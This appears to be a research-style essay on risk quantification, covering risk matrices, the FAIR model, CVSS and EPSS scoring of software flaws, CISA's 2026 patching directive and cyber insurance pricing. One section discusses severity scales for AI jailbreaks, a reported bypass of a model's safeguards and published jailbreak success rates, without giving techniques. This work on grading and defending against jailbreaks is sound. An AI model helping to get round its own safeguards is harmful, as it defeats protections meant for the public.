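The participants were members of the public who looked at one or two risks for about twenty minutes. A manager comparing forty risks might get more help from a grid than from forty paragraphs. Participants who had used matrices before did comparatively well with the standard format, so training may make up for some of its faults. But the experiments did test the situation of a board member who occasionally sees a matrix and has to make a decision from it.

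### What colour adds

Sutherland and colleagues left colour out of their matrices. Members of the same group then tested the effect of colour in two randomised experiments, described in *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023). Participants chose between ways of reducing a risk and stated how much they would pay for them. The researchers expected people to overvalue a reduction that moved a risk into a square of another colour.

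They found some evidence of this bias, mainly or only among people who were good with numbers. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out in *Which risk should I fix?*, a summary for the public, that such people are also the most likely to use risk matrices. Their summary presents the bias as established, but the journal article calls the evidence preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently in further analyses at different levels of impact.

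If the effect is real, it would skew spending toward measures that change a risk's color. The hospital's backup system would save $255,000 a year but might leave ransomware in a yellow square. A much less useful measure that moved another risk from yellow to green could look like the better purchase.

Proto and colleagues recommend dropping colour from a matrix meant to inform people. They suggest that if an organisation wants to persuade its staff to act at a certain level of risk, a colour boundary at that level might help.

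### Why people still defend matrices

Defenders of risk matrices tend to value the discussion more than the rating. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and directs decision-makers to the most serious risks, and that the robust discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues agree that filling in a matrix can make staff think about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They know of no good alternative when nobody has prior knowledge of frequency and severity, and recommend that managers consider the results when making a decision but not be bound by them.

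Matrices are also quick and cheap, and they require no loss records or statistics. This is a serious advantage, given the experience with FIPS 65.

The defence is weaker when organisations use the colours to allocate money. Cox argued that the categories contain too little information for this, because they don't show how much a safeguard would reduce a risk or what it would cost. Users can't add up the ratings either, according to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues. Fifty green risks of $50,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million a year in total, but the matrix would still show each one as green.

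Talbot also replies that critics pick badly designed matrices, and that almost nobody uses a two-by-two grid. This is fair criticism of the coin-toss example, but larger grids can go wrong in the same way. On the permitted three-by-three matrix, a risk with a severity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.95 is green, while one with a severity and probability of 0.4 is yellow, even though the green risk is larger (0.285 against 0.16). Bad designs are also common in practice. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported on a review in which most of the papers contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red squares less risky than some yellow ones.

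Better designs exist. The UK government's 2020 National Risk Register used the shape of the Cambridge group's matrix, with cells that grow as the risk increases. In weather forecasting, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a consistent way to turn a matrix into several levels of warning and to check the warnings afterwards. Forecasters are unusually well placed to use such a method because they issue warnings often and soon find out what the weather did, while a hospital that rates its ransomware risk once a year gets almost no such feedback.

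Krisper would abandon matrices and estimate each input as a range, then use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses. This would avoid the errors caused by sorting numbers into categories. It would not supply missing data or reveal a threat everyone had forgotten, and Krisper accepts that an incomplete list of factors is a problem for both methods. Krisper's research group is developing its own quantitative tool.

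### Do organisations that quantify lose less?

Cox, Krisper and the Cambridge researchers did not compare the losses of organisations that used matrices with those of organisations that used probabilities, so their work does not prove that ranking risks better leads to fewer accidents. Douglas Hubbard, whose risk management book Eight to Late reviewed, asked whether an organisation would know if its risk method didn't work. The question applies equally to the quantitative methods he prefers.

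A convincing comparison would be difficult. Suppose that quantifying risk cut a hospital's yearly chance of a ransomware attack from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 3,200 hospitals that quantify their risks and 3,200 that don't for a year, and the hospitals would have to report their attacks honestly. Even then, hospitals that choose to quantify their risks probably have larger security budgets and more experienced staff, so a lower rate of attacks might have little to do with the method.

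## The FAIR model and how many firms use it

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known alternative to the risk matrix in computer security. Jack Jones developed it in the early 2000s while he was head of information security at Nationwide, a US insurance company. By his own account, an executive had asked him how much risk the company faced and how much less it would face if it paid for his security plan, and he could only answer "lots" and "less". The Open Group, a standards consortium, published FAIR's list of factors as a standard in 2009 and added a standard for carrying out the analysis in 2013.

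### From attempts to losses

A FAIR analysis starts with one scenario, such as criminals stealing customer records from a retailer's database. The analyst then estimates how often this will cause a loss and how large the loss will be.

The number of losses per year, which FAIR calls loss event frequency, is the product of two factors. Threat event frequency is how many times a year somebody tries to steal the records. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds. (Elsewhere in computer security, a vulnerability usually means a flaw in software.) Separating the two factors is useful because a better password system makes attempts less likely to succeed but may not make them rarer.

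An analyst who can't estimate these factors directly can break them down further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come across the database and how likely they are to act when they do. Vulnerability depends on how the attackers' skill and resources compare with the strength of the defences.

FAIR also divides the size of a loss into two parts. Primary loss is what the incident costs the retailer directly, including lost sales, staff time and repairs. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a customer lawsuit or a regulator's fine. Many incidents never provoke such a reaction, so the analyst estimates its probability separately from its cost.

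### A worked example

Suppose the retailer expects four attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The loss event frequency is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years on average.

Suppose also that the median loss is $1 million, counting both primary and secondary costs, and that 90% of losses fall between $0.2 million and $5 million. A lognormal distribution fits these figures. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so losses can't be negative and a few are very large. The spread of the logarithm is σ = ln(5) / 1.645 ≈ 0.98, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The mean loss is then:

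$1 million × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $1.6 million

Multiplying this by 0.2 gives an annual loss expectancy of about $0.32 million.

The retailer would lose nothing in roughly four years out of five, so this average doesn't describe a typical year. When it did have a loss, there would be a 5% chance of losing more than $5 million. Losses that large account for about a quarter of the expected loss.

Considering the full range of losses can also change which safeguard looks best. For example, one measure might halve the attackers' chance of success, while another might cap the loss from any single theft at $2 million.

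| | Expected loss per year | Chance per year of a loss above $1 million | Chance per year of a loss above $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $0.32 million | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Half as many successes | $0.16 million | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Losses limited to $2 million | $0.22 million | 9.5% | 0% |

If the measures cost the same, the first is better on average. A retailer that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million might still prefer the second.

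In practice, the analyst would also give ranges for the number of attempts and the success rate, then run a Monte Carlo simulation of many thousands of years. Analysts usually plot the results as a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year.

The curve depends heavily on the experts' estimates of the worst losses, which are the ones they have seen least often. If the retailer's experts widened the 90% range to between $0.1 million and $10 million, the median would still be $1 million, but the expected loss would rise to $0.53 million a year. The yearly chance of losing more than $10 million would rise from about 0.2% to 1%.

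### Training experts to estimate

Douglas Hubbard proposes addressing this problem by training the experts. Hubbard and Richard Seiersen's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) calls for firms to replace qualitative methods with Bayesian statistics and Monte Carlo simulation, as Crotty and Daniel note in *Cyber threat* (2022).

Hubbard's training uses general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. For each question, trainees give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, and most find that far fewer than 90% of their ranges do. In one exercise, they choose between winning $1,000 if the answer is in their range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 90% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel isn't 90% sure and should widen the range. Hubbard reports that most people become well calibrated after about half a day.

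Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to revise an estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose an expert estimates that 5% of attacks succeed, and the analyst gives this as much weight as a record of one success in 20 attacks. The retailer then hires testers to simulate 40 attacks, and six succeed. Together that makes seven successes in 60 attacks, or about 12%, which raises the expected loss from $0.32 million to about $0.75 million a year.

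The weak point is that skill at general knowledge questions may not carry over to cyber attacks. A trainee can check a hundred trivia answers in an afternoon, while the retailer would wait about five years for a single loss to check its estimates against. Simulated attacks that resemble real ones give faster feedback on how often attacks succeed, but not on how many criminals will try or what a lawsuit would cost.

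### How many firms use it

Estimates of how many firms use FAIR, or quantify cyber risk at all, come mostly from organisations that sell or promote quantification. The FAIR Institute's *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* and its 2026 successor were both sponsored by GuidePoint Security, a consultancy, and SAFE, which sells risk quantification software and helped to set up the institute. PwC, which advises companies on quantifying cyber risk, published the full answers to its question on the subject in *New world, new rules*. Two smaller sources are *Insufficient investment, skills and data significant challenges to quantifying cyber risk*, from ORX, an association of financial firms, and *Enterprises must adopt the right framework to effectively quantify cyber risks*, from HFS Research, a firm of industry analysts.

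| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR Institute, 2025 | 402 cyber risk staff and managers | 24% use FAIR, 22% plan to |
| FAIR Institute, 2026 | 400 cyber risk staff and managers | 27% use FAIR, 31% plan to |
| PwC, 2025 edition | 2,570 executives and board members | 15% measure financial impact "to a significant extent", 29% "to a large extent" |
| PwC, 2026 edition | 2,673 executives and board members | 16% "to a significant extent", 34% "to a large extent" |
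| ORX | 30 large banks and insurers | 27% use models of FAIR's type |
| HFS Research | Number not given | 29% actively use FAIR, 48% use it occasionally |

PwC asked organisations to what extent they measured the potential financial impact of cyber risks. Its example of "a significant extent" was extensive quantification with automation and reports to executives, which is a demanding standard. Its example of "a large extent" was only "established use of cyber risk methods", which a firm with a well-run risk matrix might think it met. The 15% who chose the top answer are therefore better evidence of serious quantification than PwC's figure of 44% for the two answers combined. In banking and capital markets, 21% chose the top answer, according to PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights*.

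The word "quantification" is similarly ambiguous in surveys by the research firm Gartner. In its *Benchmarking Cyber-Risk Quantification* (2022), most of the 51 security leaders who said they had adopted quantification were using ordinal scales. The FAIR Institute avoids some of this confusion by asking about one named model.

But the institute's samples come from an unusual group of firms. It excluded firms with no cyber risk programme or fewer than 1,000 employees, and respondents had to pass a screening question about the purpose of a risk assessment. In 2025, no respondent rated their organisation's risk management as low in maturity.

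The institute's managing director acknowledged in *Interpreting Maturity* (Tucker, 2025) that the sample did not represent the industry and that many organisations still relied heavily on qualitative methods, checklists or unstructured assessments. The share of all firms using FAIR could therefore be much lower than the share in the survey. If 40% of firms had a risk programme that qualified for the survey, 24% of those used FAIR and no other firm did, just under 10% of all firms would use it.

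Forrester (2025), another research firm, says that qualitative methods "unfortunately dominate" the field. This is an analyst's judgement, not a count, but it agrees with what Crotty and Daniel heard from 16 senior practitioners in financial services. All of their organisations used a risk matrix, including some that also quantified cyber risk. Firms can evidently adopt FAIR and keep using risk matrices, so a survey that counts FAIR users won't show which of the two managers consult.

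### Why uptake has been slow

Scarce data is the explanation with the broadest support. In PwC's *Bridging the gaps to cyber resilience*, 44% of executives named data problems as a top challenge in quantifying cyber risk. ORX's banks and insurers put data first among their difficulties, and Crotty and Daniel's interviewees said that attacks and fines were changing too fast for past experience to be a good guide. In the FAIR Institute's 2026 survey, only 16% of respondents regularly used data on losses. Forrester replies that critics exaggerate how much data the method needs, and an analyst can start from expert ranges. But the resulting estimate is easy to dispute because, as the retailer's example shows, a different opinion about the worst case can change it by more than half.

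Setting up an analysis is also known to take a lot of work. In Gartner's *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)*, a 2023 survey of 227 leaders whose organisations had adopted quantification or planned to, 45% had trouble deciding what an analysis should include (scoping). Fewer lacked suitable data (31%) or complained about cost in general (11%). A large company could write hundreds of scenarios by combining different attackers, systems and types of loss, much as agencies using FIPS 65 faced thousands of separate estimates.

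Evidence on skills is mixed. Two-thirds of the firms in ORX's survey relied on training staff on the job, and 13% had no specific training. Yet only 21% of Gartner's respondents reported gaps in their teams or skills, and 9% of respondents to the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey named inadequate analyst skills as a problem in managing cyber risk. A lack of skills may be a greater obstacle at smaller firms, which these surveys mostly left out.

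In Gartner's survey, 49% of security leaders said that stakeholders struggled to understand the quantitative analysis, and 34% said that stakeholders distrusted its subjective nature. These figures are the security leaders' opinions of their audience. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) reports interviews conducted in 2021 with 18 executives, board members, security chiefs and consultants from large UK companies. It found that boards dealt with cyber risk mainly by approving a budget and asking whether it was enough. Some board members avoided further questions because they were afraid of revealing how little they knew about technology.

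This suggests that boards often don't ask for a loss estimate, which is a different problem from distrusting one. It might be easier to fix, since one consultant thought boards would benefit from seeing the impact of cyber risk in numbers. The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts, so the interviews don't show how common such boards are.

Regulators and auditors rarely insist on anything more than a matrix. In *Gartner's New CRQ Report Signals a Major Milestone*, the FAIR Institute's founder acknowledges that the US disclosure rules for listed companies, the EU's resilience law for financial firms (DORA) and its wider cybersecurity directive (NIS2) do not explicitly require quantification. Crotty and Daniel add that most of the common assessment tools based on the international risk management standard use a matrix. This does not prove that firms would quantify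 if a regulator told them to. But Gartner found that the most common uses of quantification were cyber insurance and compliance reporting, which 53% of respondents mentioned, so some firms evidently do quantify when outsiders have a use for the results.

A more cynical explanation is that managers prefer ratings that nobody can prove wrong. This is plausible, but none of these surveys tested it, and few managers would admit to it. A single firm, like the hospital with its ransomware estimate, also has too few losses to test a probability, so a manager who gave one would be unlikely to be proved wrong either. Managers may become uncomfortable earlier, when a finance director asks where the 5% success rate came from, a question nobody asks about a yellow square.

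The last explanation is that firms have seen no proof that quantification works. In the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey, 41% of respondents who quantified risk in money listed greater risk reduction among their top benefits, compared with 40% of all respondents. They were slightly less likely than average to report that the security team had gained credibility. The institute accepted that financial quantification alone made little difference, but pointed to firms that were "very successful with FAIR", of which 54% reported greater risk reduction. However, these firms had rated their own success, and people who consider a project very successful will naturally credit it with more benefits. In 2026 this group was again ahead on risk reduction, by 52% to 35%, but behind on credibility and level on spending.

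Direct evidence thus supports data, scoping and poor understanding by stakeholders as explanations for slow uptake, and the advocates' own figures show the lack of proven benefit. The evidence about regulators is indirect, and the cynical explanation remains a guess. Respondents to the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey cited organizational problems more often than any technical problem. Asked about cyber risk management as a whole, 37% mentioned poor communication between departments and 34% resistance from colleagues, while 19% said they lacked reliable intelligence about threats.

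### Is uptake speeding up?

The FAIR Institute reports that the share of organisations using FAIR or planning to rose from 46% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. Most of the increase was in plans; actual use rose from 24% to 27%, a difference that could easily arise by chance with two samples of about 400. But the 2026 respondents rated their programmes as much less mature than the 2025 respondents had, so the increase did not come from surveying more advanced firms. PwC's rise from 44% to 50% is too large to be due to chance, although nearly all of it came from the vaguer answer, "to a large extent".

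The best reason to expect faster growth is that software is removing much of the work. Forrester describes products that come with data on losses and threats, connect to a firm's security tools and update their estimates as its systems change. AI can also read suppliers' contracts and questionnaires and enter the relevant facts in a risk model. When the FAIR Institute asked in 2026 where AI would be most valuable, the most common answer was automated risk quantification, at 42%. If an analysis that once took a team several weeks takes an afternoon, scoping and skills would be much smaller obstacles. Regulators and insurers are also asking firms for better evidence about their risks, even where they don't require a probability.

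The survey figures do not yet show this happening. The share of firms using AI fell from 48% to 37%, and the share either using or experimenting with it went from 82% to 80%. The institute says that AI use "surged" from 48% to 80%, but only the second figure includes firms that were experimenting. The share of firms with mostly or fully automated systems also fell, from 72% to 64%. The 2026 report has a table in which highly automated firms report better results, but all ten figures are the same as in the 2025 report. They were probably carried over by mistake and shouldn't count as new evidence.

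AI may make the estimates less reliable as well as cheaper. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) describes the latest models as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. If attackers have such models, last year's number of attempts and success rate won't reliably predict next year's, and a program that fills in a FAIR model from past records won't account for the change.

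### Whether the numbers change decisions

Even rapid growth in FAIR's use would not show that firms act on the results. PwC's *Smarter decisions, from boardroom to business* (2025) warns that quantification too often becomes an occasional exercise in generating numbers. *Six Good Reasons Half of Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ) Programs May Fail* (Graham, 2023) quotes Gartner research in which 62% of adopters reported gains in credibility and awareness, but only 36% had reduced risk, saved money or influenced a decision. Graham worked for a company that sold FAIR software, so he had no obvious reason to emphasize the low figure.

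Records of what managers decide would be better evidence. Before showing managers a loss estimate, a firm could ask them to write down which safeguards they would buy, then record what they buy after seeing it. If the estimates matter, some choices should change, and managers should sometimes cancel a popular project because it prevents too little loss. A large company could also randomly give some of its committees a risk matrix and others a loss exceedance curve for the same proposals. Gartner found that 70% of its respondents had or planned a process for checking whether quantification affected decisions, so some firms may already have useful records.

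Banks and insurers offer the clearest examples. Some of the companies in Crotty and Daniel's interviews use quantitative estimates to allocate capital for cyber risk. In ORX's survey, 37% of firms modelled cyber risk the same way as their other operational risks, typically to calculate how much capital they needed. A higher estimate can increase the amount of capital the firm sets aside, even if nobody on the board asks about it.

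## Severity scores and exploit probabilities for software flaws

A company that estimates its losses with FAIR may wait years for enough incidents to check its figures. Predictions about software flaws are much easier to check, because attackers try thousands of known flaws every month and security firms record the attempts.

Organisations rank these flaws mainly with two systems, both run by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Both use the identifiers in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

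### How CVSS builds a score

An analyst scores a flaw by answering multiple-choice questions. In CVSS version 3.1, which is still widely used, four questions cover how difficult an attack is: whether it works over a network, needs unusual conditions, requires an account, or depends on a user doing something. Three cover harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

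Each answer has a fixed weight. Take a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet and that does the greatest possible harm, but only to the flawed component:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needed local access to the machine, the first 0.85 would become 0.55 and the score would be 8.4. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical.

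The weights reflect expert judgement, so a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a table that also relies on expert rankings. The basic score also does not account for whether attackers use the flaw, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) points out in *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies. Organisations can adjust the score for current threats and their own systems, but most don't, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary by a security practitioner.

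### How EPSS estimates a probability

Work on EPSS began in 2018 with a model simple enough for a spreadsheet. It used 16 variables to predict exploitation over the next 12 months. Sophos, a security company, notes that the kind of information in a CVSS score seemed to make little difference to the outcome, although attackers did prefer flaws that let them run their own code remotely. FIRST began publishing daily scores in January 2021, and a machine learning model with more than 1,000 variables replaced the spreadsheet version in March 2022.

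EPSS is trained on past data to estimate the probability that someone will record an attack using a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs are facts known on a given date, such as the software's maker, whether working attack code was public and how often websites mentioned the flaw. The attack records come from organisations that monitor networks, including Shadowserver and GreyNoise, and since version 4 also from malware reports and software on individual computers. EPSS recalculates every score daily, so a flaw's probability can rise sharply when someone publishes attack code.

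Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher. The company, which builds EPSS, applied both methods to about 239,000 flaws and checked which ones attackers exploited over the next 30 days.

| | CVSS 7.0 or higher | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort: share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Precision: share of those flaws that attackers exploited | 6% | 47% |
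| Coverage: share of all exploited flaws on the list | 74.6% | about the same |

The CVSS rule required organisations to fix about 121,000 flaws, while EPSS required them to fix about 14,000. Attackers went on to exploit roughly 7,000 of the flaws on each list.

CVSS still did better than chance, since a random half of all flaws would have included only about half of the exploited ones. Resilient Cyber cites research that found CVSS no better than picking flaws at random, which seems too harsh given these figures.

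Version 5 followed in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1.

### Checking the predictions

If 1,000 flaws have an EPSS score of about 10%, we would expect attackers to exploit about 100 of them in the next 30 days. If they exploit only about 50, that one month of data is enough to show that the scores are too high.

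The developers use these outcomes to revise the model. They replaced version 3 partly because it had become slightly less accurate over two years. They also adjusted version 5 to bring its probabilities closer to the observed rates, although their announcement gives no figure for calibration.

Empirical Security sells faster updates and support for EPSS, so it has an interest in good results. The overall score may also flatter the model because attackers keep returning to old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, showed attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018. It is fairly easy to predict that last month's targets will come under attack again, and a test on newly published flaws alone would say more about the model's foresight. (The tracker also showed attempts on a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.1, which a 7.0 cut-off would have left unfixed.)

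EPSS can be trained only on attacks that somebody detects. If a spy agency quietly uses a flaw against three targets, those attacks may never appear in the data, so Donn Parker's objection to estimating rare, deliberate attacks still applies to them. A high EPSS score means that someone will probably attack the flaw somewhere, not necessarily at the hospital. A FAIR analyst would still have to estimate how exposed the hospital is and what an attack would cost.

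### The surge of 2026

Prioritising flaws became much more important in 2026. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. If about half of the new flaws score 7.0 or higher, as in Empirical Security's comparison, the CVSS rule would give organisations about 50,000 more flaws to consider.

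A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock adds that more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws. FIRST had forecast 66,000 CVEs for the year, but the count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September*. Evidently, a forecast can fail when technology changes suddenly, even if it draws on a long public record.

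According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026. That share has stayed stable, so the number of exploited flaws has grown with the total. The share may still rise for this year's flaws, because the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Other counts of exploited flaws differ widely. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. EPSS collects evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, including many old ones. Even with plentiful data, a probability of exploitation means little until people agree on what counts as exploitation.

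### What tools and rules use

EPSS has spread widely in security software. Rapid7, Tenable and Qualys, which sell tools for finding and managing flaws, include its scores, according to the encyclopedia article *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*. Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams facing large numbers of AI-discovered flaws.

Rules have changed more slowly. A 2019 CISA directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical under CVSS on internet-connected systems, and 30 days to fix those rated high. In 2021 CISA added a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, with separate deadlines, after its experts saw that attackers also used flaws not rated "critical". Agencies faced no penalty for missing those deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

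CISA replaced both directives in June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), four questions determine how quickly an agency must fix a flaw:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). In the most dangerous cases, they must fix the flaw within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

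EPSS is not one of the four factors, so the government dropped the severity score without adopting its exploit probability. In Mascellino's article, EPSS appears only in a security executive's suggestion to use it alongside the catalogue and local knowledge.

CISA's questions have practical advantages. CISA publishes the answers to three of them for every flaw, so two agencies with the same exposed system should arrive at the same deadline, which an auditor can check. An EPSS score changes daily, and somebody would have to decide whether 5% or 10% was high enough to require action. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, while EPSS can give a warning beforehand. That warning can matter a great deal. Cornelißen cites data from the security firm CrowdStrike in which 88% of attacks that had public demonstration code began within 48 hours of its release.

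The new deadlines become compulsory on 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that serve the government must follow matching rules from the same day, and any that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them. The directive doesn't bind other contractors directly, but agencies have to review their contracts, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

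The payment-card industry still relies on CVSS. Businesses with card systems that connect to the internet generally need a scan by an approved company every three months, and they normally fail if it finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or higher. Even a business with good evidence that nobody will exploit the flaw would have to fix it or argue for an exception.

The federal CVSS deadlines stayed in force for more than five years after FIRST began publishing daily EPSS scores, and four years after EPSS switched to machine learning. A mandate can therefore keep a severity scale in use well after a better predictor of attacks is available. The mandate may not be the only reason CVSS stayed in use, since people also want to know how much damage a flaw could do, which EPSS doesn't estimate.

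The success of EPSS in security products suggests that probabilities can spread when outcomes are frequent and developers can check their predictions. But EPSS is also free and takes almost no work to use, unlike a FAIR analysis, and this convenience may explain much of its popularity. CISA's approach also suggests that good data won't necessarily lead a regulator to use predictions, because a regulator with a long list of actual attacks can base its deadlines on that list.

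### A severity scale for AI jailbreaks

AI companies are now developing a scale similar to CVSS for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). None of these criteria is a probability of harm.

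They closely resemble three of the four criteria in a draft that Anthropic published in July for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. The draft scores each jailbreak on:

- capability gain, meaning how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
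- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The sum determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. It would have been serious before anyone else knew of the flaw, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

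Anthropic had a recent reason to want companies and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of its models after Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic had to suspend access worldwide, although its own tests found that several less capable models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about a specific score.

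There is some justification for adding the four scores. FIPS 65 also added two index numbers, which worked because each step on either scale meant a factor of ten, so adding the indexes multiplied the quantities they stood for. Anthropic likewise intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. But the draft doesn't say how many times, or show that a point for breadth is worth as much as a point for discoverability, so nobody can convert a level into an expected loss.

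Resilient Cyber objects that severity also depends on where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls important computer systems than in a customer service chatbot. The author also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer that an independent body maintain it, such as the software security organisation OWASP. He helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, but the concern is reasonable.

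Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already publishes a relevant probability, the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 5.7%, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after twelve attempts, if the attempts were independent. But these figures come from tests and don't measure how many criminals will try or how often a successful attempt will lead to harm.

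An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need shared records of which techniques attackers used and what happened afterwards. Until companies have such records, a severity scale is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first, and companies can use it the day someone discovers a jailbreak. If governments set deadlines based on its levels in the meantime, the history of CVSS suggests that the deadlines could remain long after better evidence becomes available.

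## How insurers price cyber risk and AI risk

Insurers have a better reason than most organisations to estimate cyber risk accurately, because they lose money if they charge too little and customers if they charge too much. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited 60 people to a workshop to discuss what was holding back the market for cyber insurance. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) describes the hope that more companies would protect themselves well if insurers charged them less for doing so. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist who spoke there, added that insurers would have an incentive to find out which defences worked.

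The model was fire insurance, which gives people a reason to install smoke detectors and sprinklers. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials and companies also thought insurers could keep up with new threats better than regulators could, because insurers renew their policies every year.

The participants knew of several obstacles. Companies shared little information about incidents, apart from breaches of personal data, which they often had to disclose. There were no agreed standards for comparing companies' security. Insurers also feared a "cyber hurricane", a single event that would hit many customers at once.

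### How insurers worked out a premium

In the US, insurers that sell under a state licence must file their policies and pricing formulas with the state. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017, and found 69 different pricing formulas.

Nineteen of these were flat rates, mostly for small businesses, and only four of them accounted for how hazardous the business was. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) gives an example. The insurer assumed that 0.2% of customers would suffer a computer attack each year and that each attack would cost $49,800, for an annual loss expectancy of $99.60 per customer. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium for costs and profit, so it charged $99.60 / 0.65 ≈ $153.

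The other 50 formulas started from a base rate for the customer's size and multiplied it by a series of factors. Of these, 39 included questions about security. Slides by Romanosky and colleagues, also called *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, reproduce some of the tables that insurers used. They may come from different insurers, but together they show how one might have priced a policy for the imaginary hospital group, assuming it has assets of $200 million:

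| Step | Hospital's details | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Assets of $200 million | | $7,000 |
| Most the insurer will pay | $5 million | × 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Industry | Healthcare | × 1.20 | $25,091 |
| Security policy | Written down and reviewed every year | × 0.85 | $21,327 |

The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, could choose any final factor between 0.80 and 0.90. For a hospital with no written security policy, the range was 1.10 to 1.20. At a factor of 1.15, the premium would be $28,855, so having the document would save the hospital about $7,500 a year. A real formula had several more factors, including ones for the type of data, payment cards and past claims.

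These questions show whether a company has a policy but not whether anyone follows it. The study found 118 topics across 34 questionnaires. Many questions were about the data a company held, and few were about its computer systems. Only one questionnaire included a question about how much the company spent on security.

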